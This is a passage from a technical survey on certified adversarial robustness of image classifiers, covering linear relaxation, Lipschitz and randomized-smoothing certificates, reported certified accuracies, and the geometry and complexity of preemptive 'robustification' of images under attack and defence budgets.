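This proves that the input is robust. Most of the dependence on x' has cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. With many inputs, step 4 uses the dual norm, as for a linear classifier, so the minimum of w·x' + b over the ball is w·x + b − ε‖w‖_q. If a ReLU's output adds to the margin, the verifier needs a line below the graph instead, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. The bound equals the true minimum here only because the line touches the ReLU graph where the margin is smallest. In larger networks, the bound is usually lower than the true minimum.

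CROWN needs the range [l, u] for every ReLU, and computing them all by linear relaxation takes too long in a large network. CROWN-IBP computes the ranges with interval arithmetic and uses linear relaxation only for the final margin. With one hidden layer, as here, the two methods give the same result. Frosio and Kautz use CROWN-IBP as a compromise between speed and tightness.

Splitting the problem can make even the interval method work. For x' between −0.1 and 0.5, intervals give a margin of at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for x' between 0.5 and 1.1 they give at least 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4. Both margins are positive, so together they prove that the input is robust. Anderson and colleagues built Charon, a verifier that splits the input region this way and searches each piece for both a proof and an attack. De Palma notes that verifiers typically split on whether a ReLU is on or off. Either way, the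 number of pieces can double with each split, so a verifier can run out of time on a robust image.

### The margin vector and the worst-case cross-entropy

With more than two classes, a proof needs a positive margin over every wrong class. Frosio and Kautz collect the bounds in a margin vector. Let t be the true class, and let y_j^l and y_j^u be the lower and upper bounds on the score of class j over the whole ball. Then

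$$m_t = 0, \qquad m_j = y_t^l - y_j^u \quad \text{for } j \neq t.$$

If m_j is positive for every wrong class, the input is robust. Taken literally, this formula bounds each score separately. In the example, A's lowest score is 0.9 and B's highest is 1.1, so the result is −0.2 even with linear relaxation. De Palma instead bounds the difference between the two scores, which gives a lower bound of 0.9. In this example, that choice matters as much as the choice between interval bounds and linear relaxation.

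Training needs a single number that measures how far an input is from having a certificate. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class. Frosio and Kautz apply softmax to the negated margins, so that a small margin gives a wrong class a large share, and get the worst-case cross-entropy

$$E(x) = -\log \frac{e^{-m_t}}{\sum_k e^{-m_k}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

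E is an upper bound on the ordinary cross-entropy for every perturbation in the ball. In the two-class example, a margin of 0.9 gives E = 0.34, and a margin of −0.2 gives 0.80. Whenever E is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the exponentials sum to less than 1, so all the margins are positive and the input is certified. The converse holds only for two classes. For example, an input with a margin of 0.1 over each of nine wrong classes is certified even though E is about 2.2.

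In certified training, developers adjust the network's weights to lower E on the training images. Interval bounds, though loose, work better for this than tighter bounds, which De Palma attributes to the interval bounds' smoothness and continuity. The best recent methods combine a loss computed from interval bounds with one computed from attacks. A defender can instead keep the weights fixed and lower E by changing the image.

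### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

If a network's scores never change by more than a known Lipschitz constant L times the change in the input, a certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. For a predicted class y and scores F, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where the p-norm measures changes in both the input and the scores. The factor 2^{1/q} appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. It equals 2 for p = ∞ and √2 for p = 2.

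In the small network, L = 1 and the margin at x = 0.5 is 1, so for p = ∞ the certified radius is 0.5, no better than with intervals. The margin's slope never exceeds 1, so bounding the margin directly gives a radius of 1, which is enough to certify robustness at ε = 0.6. The true radius is still larger, because the margin doesn't start to fall until x' drops below 0.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L for an ordinary deep network, but that L is usually so large that the certificate is worthless. Developers therefore build networks whose layers cannot amplify a change, so that L is at most 1. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one, ResNet-56, on a CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.24 on the same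 image. The method doesn't extend easily to transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It builds a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original classifier C on each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are two classes and C answers A on a share p > 1/2 of all possible noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then answers A under every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is less than

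$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

The proof asks how badly a perturbation δ could affect the vote. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance of ‖δ‖₂. Of all the classifiers that answer A on a share p of the original cloud, the shift hurts most when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. In that case A's share falls to

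$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and this stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. With more classes, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the share of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues also showed that these shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

The certificate applies to g, not to C, which may be easy to fool at the same image. Since ε-robustness is relative to a classifier, the guarantee is useful only if the server that receives the image runs g. The same condition applies if a defender combines smoothing with a defensive perturbation.

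The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. The defender has to use a lower confidence limit estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If the network answers A on all 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, so the certified radius can't exceed 2.46σ however stable the network is. At that confidence level, 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones.

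Gaussian smoothing is also poorly suited to ℓ∞ attacks. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists its ℓ∞ radius as σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d for an input with d values. To certify a CIFAR-10 image against an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 with σ = 0.5, p would have to be at least 99.975%. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take more than 27,000 noisy copies, all assigned to the same class.

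### How much can be certified in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and a verifier proves robust. The remaining share is the certified error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several standard tests. Its method trains a network on interval bounds while teaching it to imitate an attack-trained teacher. The table adds De Palma's result for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. All budgets are for p = ∞.

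| Dataset | ε | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
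| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% | De Palma |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two percentages in each row, so for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is known to within a percentage point. But it is low, and making the network certifiable greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. The teacher for that row got 73.55% of them right, almost 20 points more than the certifiable network.

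SortNet, an older design whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, does better on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with 40.39% certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

The teachers' results show how much measured certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit. Melis and colleagues put the certified accuracy of all their teachers at roughly zero because their verifier couldn't certify any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are weak evidence for this. De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher, a different network trained in a similar way, had 17.4% certified accuracy on the first 500 images at ℓ∞ 1/255.

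Smoothing can handle full-size photographs, but only for small ℓ2 budgets. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that Gaussian smoothing certified 56.08% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, while a 2023 method with deterministic proofs and a different network certified 35.0%. Smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the network per image, while the deterministic method needed one.

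Zargarbashi and colleagues use less computation by replacing the certificate with a simpler test, which they calibrate so that on average it wrongly accepts a flipped answer for at most 5% of future inputs. This may be good enough for some services, but it doesn't prove that any particular image is ε-robust.

All these figures are for ordinary test images, which no defender has moved away from a decision boundary beforehand.

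### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certificates may be closer to security theatre than to security. Their main objection is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of answer, and an image that someone has already attacked can also have a certificate. So a certificate can't be used to detect whether someone has tampered with an image before it reaches the server.

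Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use of certificates that doesn't require the server to know this, though they are not replying to Cullen and colleagues. If the received picture has a certificate of radius r and the attacker changed the original by at most r, then the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers known to stay within the bound. An attacker who exceeds the bound can push the picture so far into a wrong class that it gets a certificate there.

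The objection is even weaker against robustification, because the defender certifies the picture before any attacker can access it and so knows that it is clean, although the certified answer could still be wrong.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a certificate to learn which region they needn't search. That is a good reason to keep certificates private, but knowing the region only speeds up the search for attacks outside the certified ball. Their claim that an attacker can negate a certificate by switching to another norm is too strong. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 still rules out every ℓ∞ attack smaller than 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. But it doesn't rule out ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, and a slight rotation of the image can exceed either bound.

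The rest of the dispute is about how people will behave. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent about other safeguards. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees that came to be used as advertising, and offer no data on people who use certificates. The objection seems fair as advice on describing certificates, but it doesn't make the proofs less valid.

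### Rounding and 8-bit files

A certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified, so some of its certificates were wrong. Brau and colleagues also point to a more general problem. The usual method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

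A defender may compute a defensive perturbation to many decimal places, certify the resulting image, and then save it as an 8-bit file. Saving rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, which changes it by up to 1/510, so the classifier receives a slightly different image from the certified one. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε for the computed image therefore guarantees only a radius of ε − 1/510 for the saved one.

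With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, whether rounding matters depends on whether the attacker may use the full budget. Under Definition 1, an attacker who sends 8-bit images can change each value by at most seven steps of 1/255. Rounding adds at most half a step, so the total is at most 7.5 steps and the proof still applies. If the attacker may use all eight steps, the total can reach 8.5 and the certificate no longer applies.

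Under the ℓ2 norm, the half-step rounding errors add up across the image's values. Rounding shifts a CIFAR-10 image by at most √3072/510 ≈ 0.11, and typically by about 0.06. A full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the typical shift is about 0.44, three times the radius of 0.14 in the smoothing results above. Random rounding errors are unlikely to fool a classifier, but a certificate with radius 0.14 no longer covers the rounded image that the defender sends.

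The defender can avoid the problem by rounding first and certifying the rounded picture. If the service also compresses or resizes pictures, the proof has to cover those steps or start from the pixel values that the classifier receives.

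## Robustification and when it can succeed

A photograph that isn't ε-robust may have a neighbour that is, and a defender who holds the photograph first can send the neighbour instead. Frosio and Kautz call the search for such a neighbour robustification. Their Definition 2 takes an input x and a classifier C, and the task is to find a defensive perturbation δ_D with ‖δ_D‖_p < ε_D such that x + δ_D is ε_A-robust. Written out in full, the condition is

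$$\exists\,\delta_D,\ \|\delta_D\|_p < \varepsilon_D, \quad \text{such that} \quad \forall\,\delta_A,\ \|\delta_A\|_p < \varepsilon_A: \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta_D+\delta_A) = t(x).$$

Moon and colleagues had already defined nearly the same thing for their grey-box attacker, who doesn't know about the defence and so searches around the altered image. They call an original image preemptively robust if some image x_r within the defender's budget gets the original's true class and lies in the ε_A-robust region. (They have a separate definition for the white-box attacker.)

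| | Frosio and Kautz | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the definition describes | a process of finding δ_D | a property of the original image |
| Limit on the defender | size below ε_D | size at most ε_D |
| Limit on the attacker | size below ε_A | size at most ε_A |
| Correct class | part of ε_A-robustness | a separate condition |
| Pixel values outside 0 to 1 | not excluded | excluded |

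An image is called "preemptively robust" if there is a robust image nearby. The name is slightly misleading, because the original image may be very easy to attack.

### One perturbation against every attack

The order of "there exists" and "for all" matters because the defender must commit to a single δ_D, and the attacker sees the result before choosing δ_A. If the order were reversed, the defender could pick a different correction for each attack, which is easier.

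Suppose inputs are single numbers and the classifier outputs the true class only from 0.3 to 0.7. Let x = 0.5, ε_A = 0.25 and ε_D = 0.1. Every attack leaves the input between 0.25 and 0.75, so a defender who moves second and knows the attack can push the input back into the class with a change of at most 0.05. A defender who moves first can't succeed, because every point in the class is within 0.2 of an end and the attack can move it by 0.25.

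A defender who moves first has an information advantage because it has the clean image, while one who cleans up afterwards has to guess what the attacker changed. Frosio and Kautz write that the first actor to move has a significant advantage, but the definition alone doesn't support this. A fully informed defender moving second can guarantee anything it could guarantee by moving first, with the same δ_D.

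An image can satisfy Definition 2 even if nobody can prove that it does. The word "certified" comes from the method. Frosio and Kautz search for δ_D by lowering the worst-case cross-entropy, and a low enough value is a certificate. Moon and colleagues search with simulated attacks, so a success means only that the attacks they tried failed on that image. With either method, a suitable δ_D may exist even if the search fails.

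### How hard the search is

Checking whether a candidate input is robust requires deciding whether an attack on it exists, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Robustification also requires searching over candidates.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied a problem with the same "exists, for all" form from the attacker's side. They propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which attacks every incoming image with budget ε and flags the image if the attack succeeds. An attacker with a larger budget ε' can fool it only by robustifying a wrong answer, which means finding an image that gets the same wrong label everywhere within ε. Swapping the right and wrong labels gives the problem of a defender with a misclassified image, an attack budget of ε and a defence budget of ε'.

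They proved that deciding whether such an image exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that would be in NP given a device that answers any NP question in one step. According to a standard conjecture, even instant answers to "does this image have an attack?" would not make every Σ₂ᵖ problem efficiently solvable. The theorem assumes a misclassified starting image, but its proof extends to correctly classified ones because, in the networks it constructs, correcting the answer at the starting point alone doesn't create or destroy any robust point, as long as there are at least two inputs.

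One can change the network instead of the image, but Marro and Lombardi showed that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust at a single input is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

These are worst-case results about networks built to encode logic puzzles, so we can't use them to predict how long robustification takes for a network trained on photographs. Marro and Lombardi expect some of the difficulty to carry over, because logic problems of the "exists, for all" form are much harder in practice than plain "exists" problems. They also expect the search to be easy when the outer budget is much larger than the inner one, which for a defender means ε_D much larger than ε_A.

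Their results hold for every p because they assume inputs of limited precision, such as 8-bit images. For real-valued inputs, Wurm places the check in co-NP only for p = 1 and p = ∞, since the other norms don't give linear constraints. Wurm also shows that the check takes polynomial time for purely linear networks under those two norms.

An exact method does exist, from a different field. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a model's decision, for example the salary at which a bank's model would have approved a loan. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look for the nearest point where the model gives the wanted answer throughout a surrounding ball, so that an applicant who slightly misses the target still gets the loan. Their algorithm alternates between two problems:

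1. Start with a list that contains only the zero perturbation.
2. Find the point nearest to x that gets the wanted answer under every perturbation on the list.
3. Find the perturbation in the ball that lowers the score at that point the most. If the answer stays the same, stop.
4. Otherwise add this perturbation to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 covers only some of the possible attacks, so the distance it finds is never more than the true minimum. If that distance reaches ε_D, this proves that robustification is impossible. Neither Frosio and Kautz's method nor Moon and colleagues' can provide such a proof.

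The algorithm finishes in finitely many steps, up to a small tolerance, if the inputs are bounded and the score is Lipschitz continuous. Otherwise it can fail. Maragno and colleagues give an example in which the score is not Lipschitz continuous because it jumps from 1 to 0. The algorithm's answers converge to −1/3, although only points at or below −1/2 are robust.

For image classifiers, the obstacle is the amount of computation that the exact attack in step 3 requires. Marro and Lombardi ran an exact attack and several ordinary ones on about 4,600 images, using networks with at most about 80,000 parameters, and needed roughly 45,000 core-hours. Robustifying a single image this way could take many exact attacks. But the ordinary attacks came close to the exact answer. The nearest adversarial example they found was on average 4.09% farther away than the true nearest one on MNIST, and 2.21%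 farther on CIFAR-10. A defender could therefore use ordinary attacks in step 3 and leave some margin, but would lose the proof.

### What the triangle inequality rules out

Some cases are hopeless for any search. For a correctly classified x, a defensive perturbation can raise the robust radius by at most its own size:

$$r(x+\delta_D) \le r(x) + \|\delta_D\|_p .$$

If C misclassifies x + δ_D, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds. Otherwise, take any point x' that C puts in a different class. By the triangle inequality, its distance from x + δ_D is at most ‖x' − x‖_p + ‖δ_D‖_p. Choosing x' as close to x as possible gives the result.

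Robustification needs r(x + δ_D) ≥ ε_A, and ‖δ_D‖_p is less than ε_D, so

$$\varepsilon_D > \varepsilon_A - r(x).$$

For example, an image with an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255 needs a defence budget of more than 5/255 to withstand attacks of 8/255. If r(x) is already at least ε_A, the defender can leave the image unchanged.

A misclassified image needs more. Let s be the distance from x to the nearest point that C assigns to x's true class. If x + δ_D is ε_A-robust, every point closer to it than ε_A belongs to the true class. Now walk from x + δ_D in a straight line towards x. The walk stays inside the true class until it has covered a distance of ε_A, and from there it is at least s to x. Hence ‖δ_D‖_p ≥ ε_A + s, and

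$$\varepsilon_D > \varepsilon_A + s.$$

If ε_D ≤ ε_A, no misclassified input can be robustified. The defender moves the image by less than the attacker can, so the attacker can restore the original, which the classifier gets wrong. Marro and Lombardi make the same observation about Counter-Attack, and it also holds for Moon and colleagues' closed balls. With equal budgets, then, the classifier's accuracy under attack after robustification cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy.

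### Thin regions and sharp corners

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success. In the example where the true class occupies only the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the point with the largest radius is 0.5, with a radius of 0.2. If ε_A is above 0.2, no defence budget is large enough, because there is no robust point to move to.

In general, robustification requires the class region to contain a ball of radius ε_A, and even a very large region may not contain one. For images with 3,072 pixel values, a region may span the whole image space in 3,071 directions and still be too thin in the last to contain the ball.

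Even where a robust point exists, reaching it may take a larger perturbation if the boundary has a corner. Suppose inputs are pairs of numbers and the classifier outputs the true class when both numbers exceed 0.2.

The input (0.3, 0.3) has a radius of 0.1 for every p, because lowering either number by 0.1 is enough to change the answer. To withstand ε_A = 0.3, both numbers have to reach 0.5. For p = ∞, this requires a defensive perturbation of size 0.2, which is the minimum from the triangle inequality. For p = 2, the size is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.283, because the defender has to move away from two boundaries at once. With n numbers and n such boundaries, the required ℓ2 perturbation is √n times the minimum, or about 55 times for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

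Frosio and Kautz describe class regions as valleys. In their account, training a classifier against attacks widens the valleys, and robustification moves each image towards the centre of one. When they searched on CIFAR-10 for images that could withstand twice the actual attack budget, accuracy on unattacked images fell. They attribute this to robust regions of that size being "hard or impossible to find". We can't tell which from their experiment, and a better search would help only if such regions exist.

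### The set of inputs that can be robustified

Two operations from image analysis describe exactly which inputs a defender can save. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, use them to study classifiers trained against attacks. Let A be the set of points that C assigns to class t, and Aᶜ the set of all other points. The erosion and dilation of A are

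$$A^{-\varepsilon} = \{x : \mathrm{dist}(x, A^c) \ge \varepsilon\}, \qquad A^{\varepsilon} = \{x : \mathrm{dist}(x, A) < \varepsilon\}.$$

Eroding A by ε_A leaves the points that are ε_A-robust for class t. Dilating the result by ε_D adds every point from which the defender can reach one of them. An input of class t can therefore be robustified exactly when it lies in

$$\big(A^{-\varepsilon_A}\big)^{\varepsilon_D}.$$

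These versions of the operations match the strict inequalities in Definition 2. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) uses closed balls, which match Moon and colleagues' definition. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) instead expands the set of misclassified points by a ball, which gives all the points that an attacker can exploit. The points outside this expanded set form the erosion.

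For the class between 0.3 and 0.7, the set looks like this (the intervals in the last column exclude their endpoints):

| ε_A | Robust points | ε_D | Inputs that can be robustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.2 | only 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.25 | none | any | none |

In the third row, the defence budget exceeds the attack budget by 0.05, so the defender can robustify misclassified inputs that lie up to 0.05 outside the class.

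When the budgets are equal, the set is called the opening of A. Bungert and colleagues list two of its properties. First, the opening always lies inside A, which means equal budgets can't save a misclassified input. Second, eroding the opening gives the same set as eroding A, so the parts of A that the opening removes contain no robust points. Those parts are the thin strips and, for p = 2, the tips of sharp corners.

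In theory, a two-class classifier can do without the parts of a class region that lie outside every ε-ball contained in that region, without becoming less robust. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) notes that taking the opening of an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem, which removes these parts, can give another solution. This is because the opening keeps all the robust points of its own class and, by shrinking the region, can only add robust points to the other class. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* shows that some classifier with the lowest possible error under attack is "pseudo-certifiably robust", meaning that every point lies in some ε-ball within its own class region. If the defender and attacker have equal perturbation budgets, the defender could robustify every input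 that such a classifier gets right.

This result concerns ideal classifiers whose regions can have any shape, and a trained network's regions may look quite different. In practice, however, Moon and colleagues report finding robust points for most of the correctly classified images in their experiments, though they tested most of these points with attacks rather than proving them robust.

### Robustifying the two-pixel image

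A linear classifier with two classes has no thin regions or corners, since each class fills one side of a flat boundary. The earlier classifier has score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5, where a positive score means class A. The image (0.5, 0.5) has score 1, so it is in class A, and its ℓ∞ radius is 1/7 ≈ 0.143.

The best defence for p = ∞ is the best attack in reverse. Raising both values by d adds 7d to the score, and dividing by the dual norm of the weights, which is 7, gives

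$$r = \frac{1 + 7d}{7} = \frac{1}{7} + d.$$

The radius grows by the full size of the perturbation, so the necessary condition ε_D > ε_A − r(x) is also sufficient as long as the pixel limits don't interfere. With ε_D = 0.2, the defender can move the image to just short of (0.7, 0.7) and raise the radius to about 0.343. A budget just over 0.157 is enough to withstand ε_A = 0.3. The image then moves to about (0.657, 0.657), and an attacker who lowers both values by 0.3 only just reaches the boundary.

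How much the radius grows depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If the defender raised x₂ by 0.2 but lowered x₁ by 0.2, the score would rise by only 0.2 and the radius by less than 0.03.

Now suppose the image is (0.3, 0.3) and its true class is still A. The score is −0.4, so the classifier misclassifies it, and the distance to the class A region is s = 0.4/7 ≈ 0.057. Making the image robust to ε_A = 0.1 requires a budget just over ε_A + s ≈ 0.157. A defender with a budget of 0.1 can get the image classified correctly but can't make it 0.1-robust.

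### When pixels reach their limits

A real image can't have values below 0 or above 1, and this changes the results in three ways.

Even a class with no boundary on its far side now has a maximum radius. The valid image furthest inside class A is (1, 1), with a score of 4.5 and a radius of about 0.643. No defence budget is large enough to protect any image against an attack budget of 0.7.

Images near a pixel limit also need a larger budget to robustify. At (0.95, 0.2) the score is 1.15 and the radius is about 0.164. Without pixel limits, a budget just over 0.136 would be enough for ε_A = 0.3. But x₁ can rise by only 0.05, so most of the increase in the score must come from x₂, and the defender needs a budget just over 0.2 to reach (1, 0.4).

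The limits constrain the attacker too, and this can make a defensive perturbation useless. At (1, 0) the score is 0.5. An attacker who must send a valid image can't lower x₂, so must lower x₁ by 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167. The defender can't raise x₁ and can only raise x₂. Raising it to 0.1 lifts the score to 0.9, but the attacker can return x₂ to 0 while lowering x₁ by the same 0.167. With p = ∞, only the largest change counts, so undoing the defence doesn't make the attack any larger. The radius starts to grow only when x₂ passes 0.167. A defensive perturbation of 0.2, to (1, 0.2), raises the score from 0.5 to 1.3 but the radius only from 0.167 to 0.186.

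## The attack budget and the defence budget

The condition ε_D > ε_A − r(x) puts the two budgets on one scale, but they mean different things. The attack budget ε_A is an assumption about how much an opponent will change the picture. If real attackers make larger changes, a proof of ε_A-robustness is still valid but doesn't cover those changes. The defence budget ε_D is the most that the defender is willing to alter its own picture. The defender can always check that it has kept to ε_D, but can't check that attackers will keep to ε_A.

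### Four magnitudes in one experiment

Definition 2 contains two limits, but Frosio and Kautz use four in their experiments. One of the extra limits applies when the defender computes defensive perturbations or trains a robustifier R, a network that produces them. The other applies during training of the classifier C.

| Symbol | What it limits | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_D | the defensive perturbation | the defender |
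| ε_A | the attack in the final test | the tester, standing in for the attacker |
| ε_A^R | the attack assumed while robustifying | the defender |
| ε_A^C | the attack assumed while training C | the classifier's developer |

The final claim includes only ε_D and ε_A. If a verifier certifies an altered image at 8/255, the image is 8/255-robust regardless of earlier assumptions. The other two limits affect how often robustification succeeds.

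The certified error depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. On handwritten digits, with ε_D, ε_A and ε_A^R all at 0.3, it was 3.4% for a classifier trained at 0.3, 4.8% for one trained at 0.4, and 100% for one trained at 0.2. AutoAttack caused errors on 94% of the digits for the classifier trained at 0.2, so its high certified error wasn't just due to a weak verifier.

The attack size assumed while robustifying, ε_A^R, has a smaller and less obvious effect. On CIFAR-10, with ε_A = 8/255 and ε_D = 32/255, the certified error was 49.7% when the defender assumed attacks of 4/255, 50.9% at 8/255, and 57.6% at 16/255. Overestimating the attack can therefore weaken the defence, so ε_A^R is best treated as a setting to tune.

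In practice, defenders don't know the attacker's budget, so a defence may face attacks of any size. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) kept the defence budget ε_D at 8/255 and varied the size of a PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| ε_A | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Share of errors removed |
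|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 92.8% | 40% |
| 8/255 | 77.1% | 88.1% | 48% |
| 16/255 | 38.0% | 60.3% | 36% |

Wang and colleagues stress that the gain grows from 5 points to 22 as the attack gets stronger, but a stronger attack also leaves more errors to remove. As a share of those errors, the gain is largest when the budgets are equal and smallest at 16/255. No proof backs these figures, so a better attack could lower them.

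### Equal budgets or a larger one for the defender

Moon and colleagues set the two budgets equal in all their experiments because they find this assumption natural. They give no further argument for it, but they require the altered picture to look the same as the original. If 8/255 is about the largest change that people overlook, it is a sensible limit for both sides. Equal budgets also prevent the defender from winning trivially. With ε_D above 1, the defender could replace the picture with any other, such as a very robust one of the same class, preserving little of the original except its label.

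The argument for a larger defence budget is that the defender owns the picture and, unlike an attacker, doesn't have to hide the changes, as long as the picture stays useful. Frosio and Kautz add that in cars and robots, often nobody looks at the raw image. Their defence budgets go up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10, against attacks of 8/255. For TinyImageNet, they use a defence budget of 16/255 with a classifier trained against attacks of 1/255.

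The defence budget is largest for printed letters, where ε_D = 1 lets any part of a letter turn from black to white, while the attack budget is 0.1. Here the defence budget limits how much the defender can redesign the letter before anyone photographs it, and the attack budget limits how much the attacker can alter the photograph. A reader has no original letter to compare with, so a large ε_D does little harm as long as the letter stays legible.

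One problem with the argument about cars and robots is that if nobody looks at the image, nobody will notice a large attack either. A large ε_D with a small ε_A therefore needs some other limit on the attacker, such as an automatic check on incoming images, but Frosio and Kautz don't specify one.

A larger ε_D helps, so results at different defence budgets aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues tested Frosio and Kautz's method at ε_D = 8/255 and found no benefit, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 74.0% for undefended images. They attribute this to the small budget, but in Frosio and Kautz's CIFAR-10 tests, a robustifier with the same ε_D reduced the error under AutoAttack from 66.3% to 61.4%. The classifier is a more likely explanation, because Frosio and Kautz train a robustifier for one particular classifier and Wang and colleagues tested on a different one.

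A defence doesn't need a norm budget. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, sharpen the picture and control the strength with a coefficient α, so the size of the change depends on the picture. Smooth areas hardly change, while fine detail can change a lot. At α = 0.25, the strongest setting in most of their tests, a single mid-grey pixel on a black background would become white, a change of 0.5, or about 16 times 8/255. Sharpened photographs can still look normal, so an ℓ∞ budget would be a poor measure of how visibly this defence alters them.

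### The centre of the attacker's ball

An attack budget limits the distance from a chosen starting point. In Definition 2, that point is the altered image x + δ_D, but it could also be the original x.

If the attacker's ball is centred on the image the defender has altered, the attacked image can lie up to ε_D + ε_A from the original, where ε_D is the defence budget and ε_A is the attack budget. With equal budgets of ε, this distance is 2ε, which Wang and colleagues describe as harder for the defence. However, the defender chooses the centre of the ball, which makes the extra distance less of a disadvantage.

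In the earlier example, the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) is scored by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5, and the ℓ∞ attack budget is 0.3. If the defender moves the image to (0.66, 0.66), its radius becomes about 0.303. The attacker can then move it almost as far as (0.96, 0.96), which is 0.46 from the original but deep inside the correct class. The classifier gets (0.35, 0.35) wrong, with a score of −0.05, but the attacker can't reach that point because it is 0.31 from the altered image.

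The same point is only 0.15 from the original image x, so an attacker whose ball is centred on x may use it. The set of images permitted to this attacker doesn't depend on δ_D. An attacker who knew x could therefore succeed whenever x wasn't ε_A-robust, whatever the defensive perturbation. The defence can work only because the attacker never saw x and has to guess it.

Moon and colleagues' white-box definition is built on this guess. The attacker knows the classifier and the defender's algorithm, receives the altered image, and produces an attacked image a. The original x counts as preemptively robust against this attacker if

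$$\hat{y}(a) = t(x) \quad \text{or} \quad \|a - x\|_p > \varepsilon_A .$$

The defender wins if the classifier correctly classifies the attacker's output a, or if a is too far from the original image, which the attacker couldn't see. This is much weaker than ε-robustness because it concerns the output of one attack algorithm. An attack that guesses the original better may succeed on an image that withstood the previous one.

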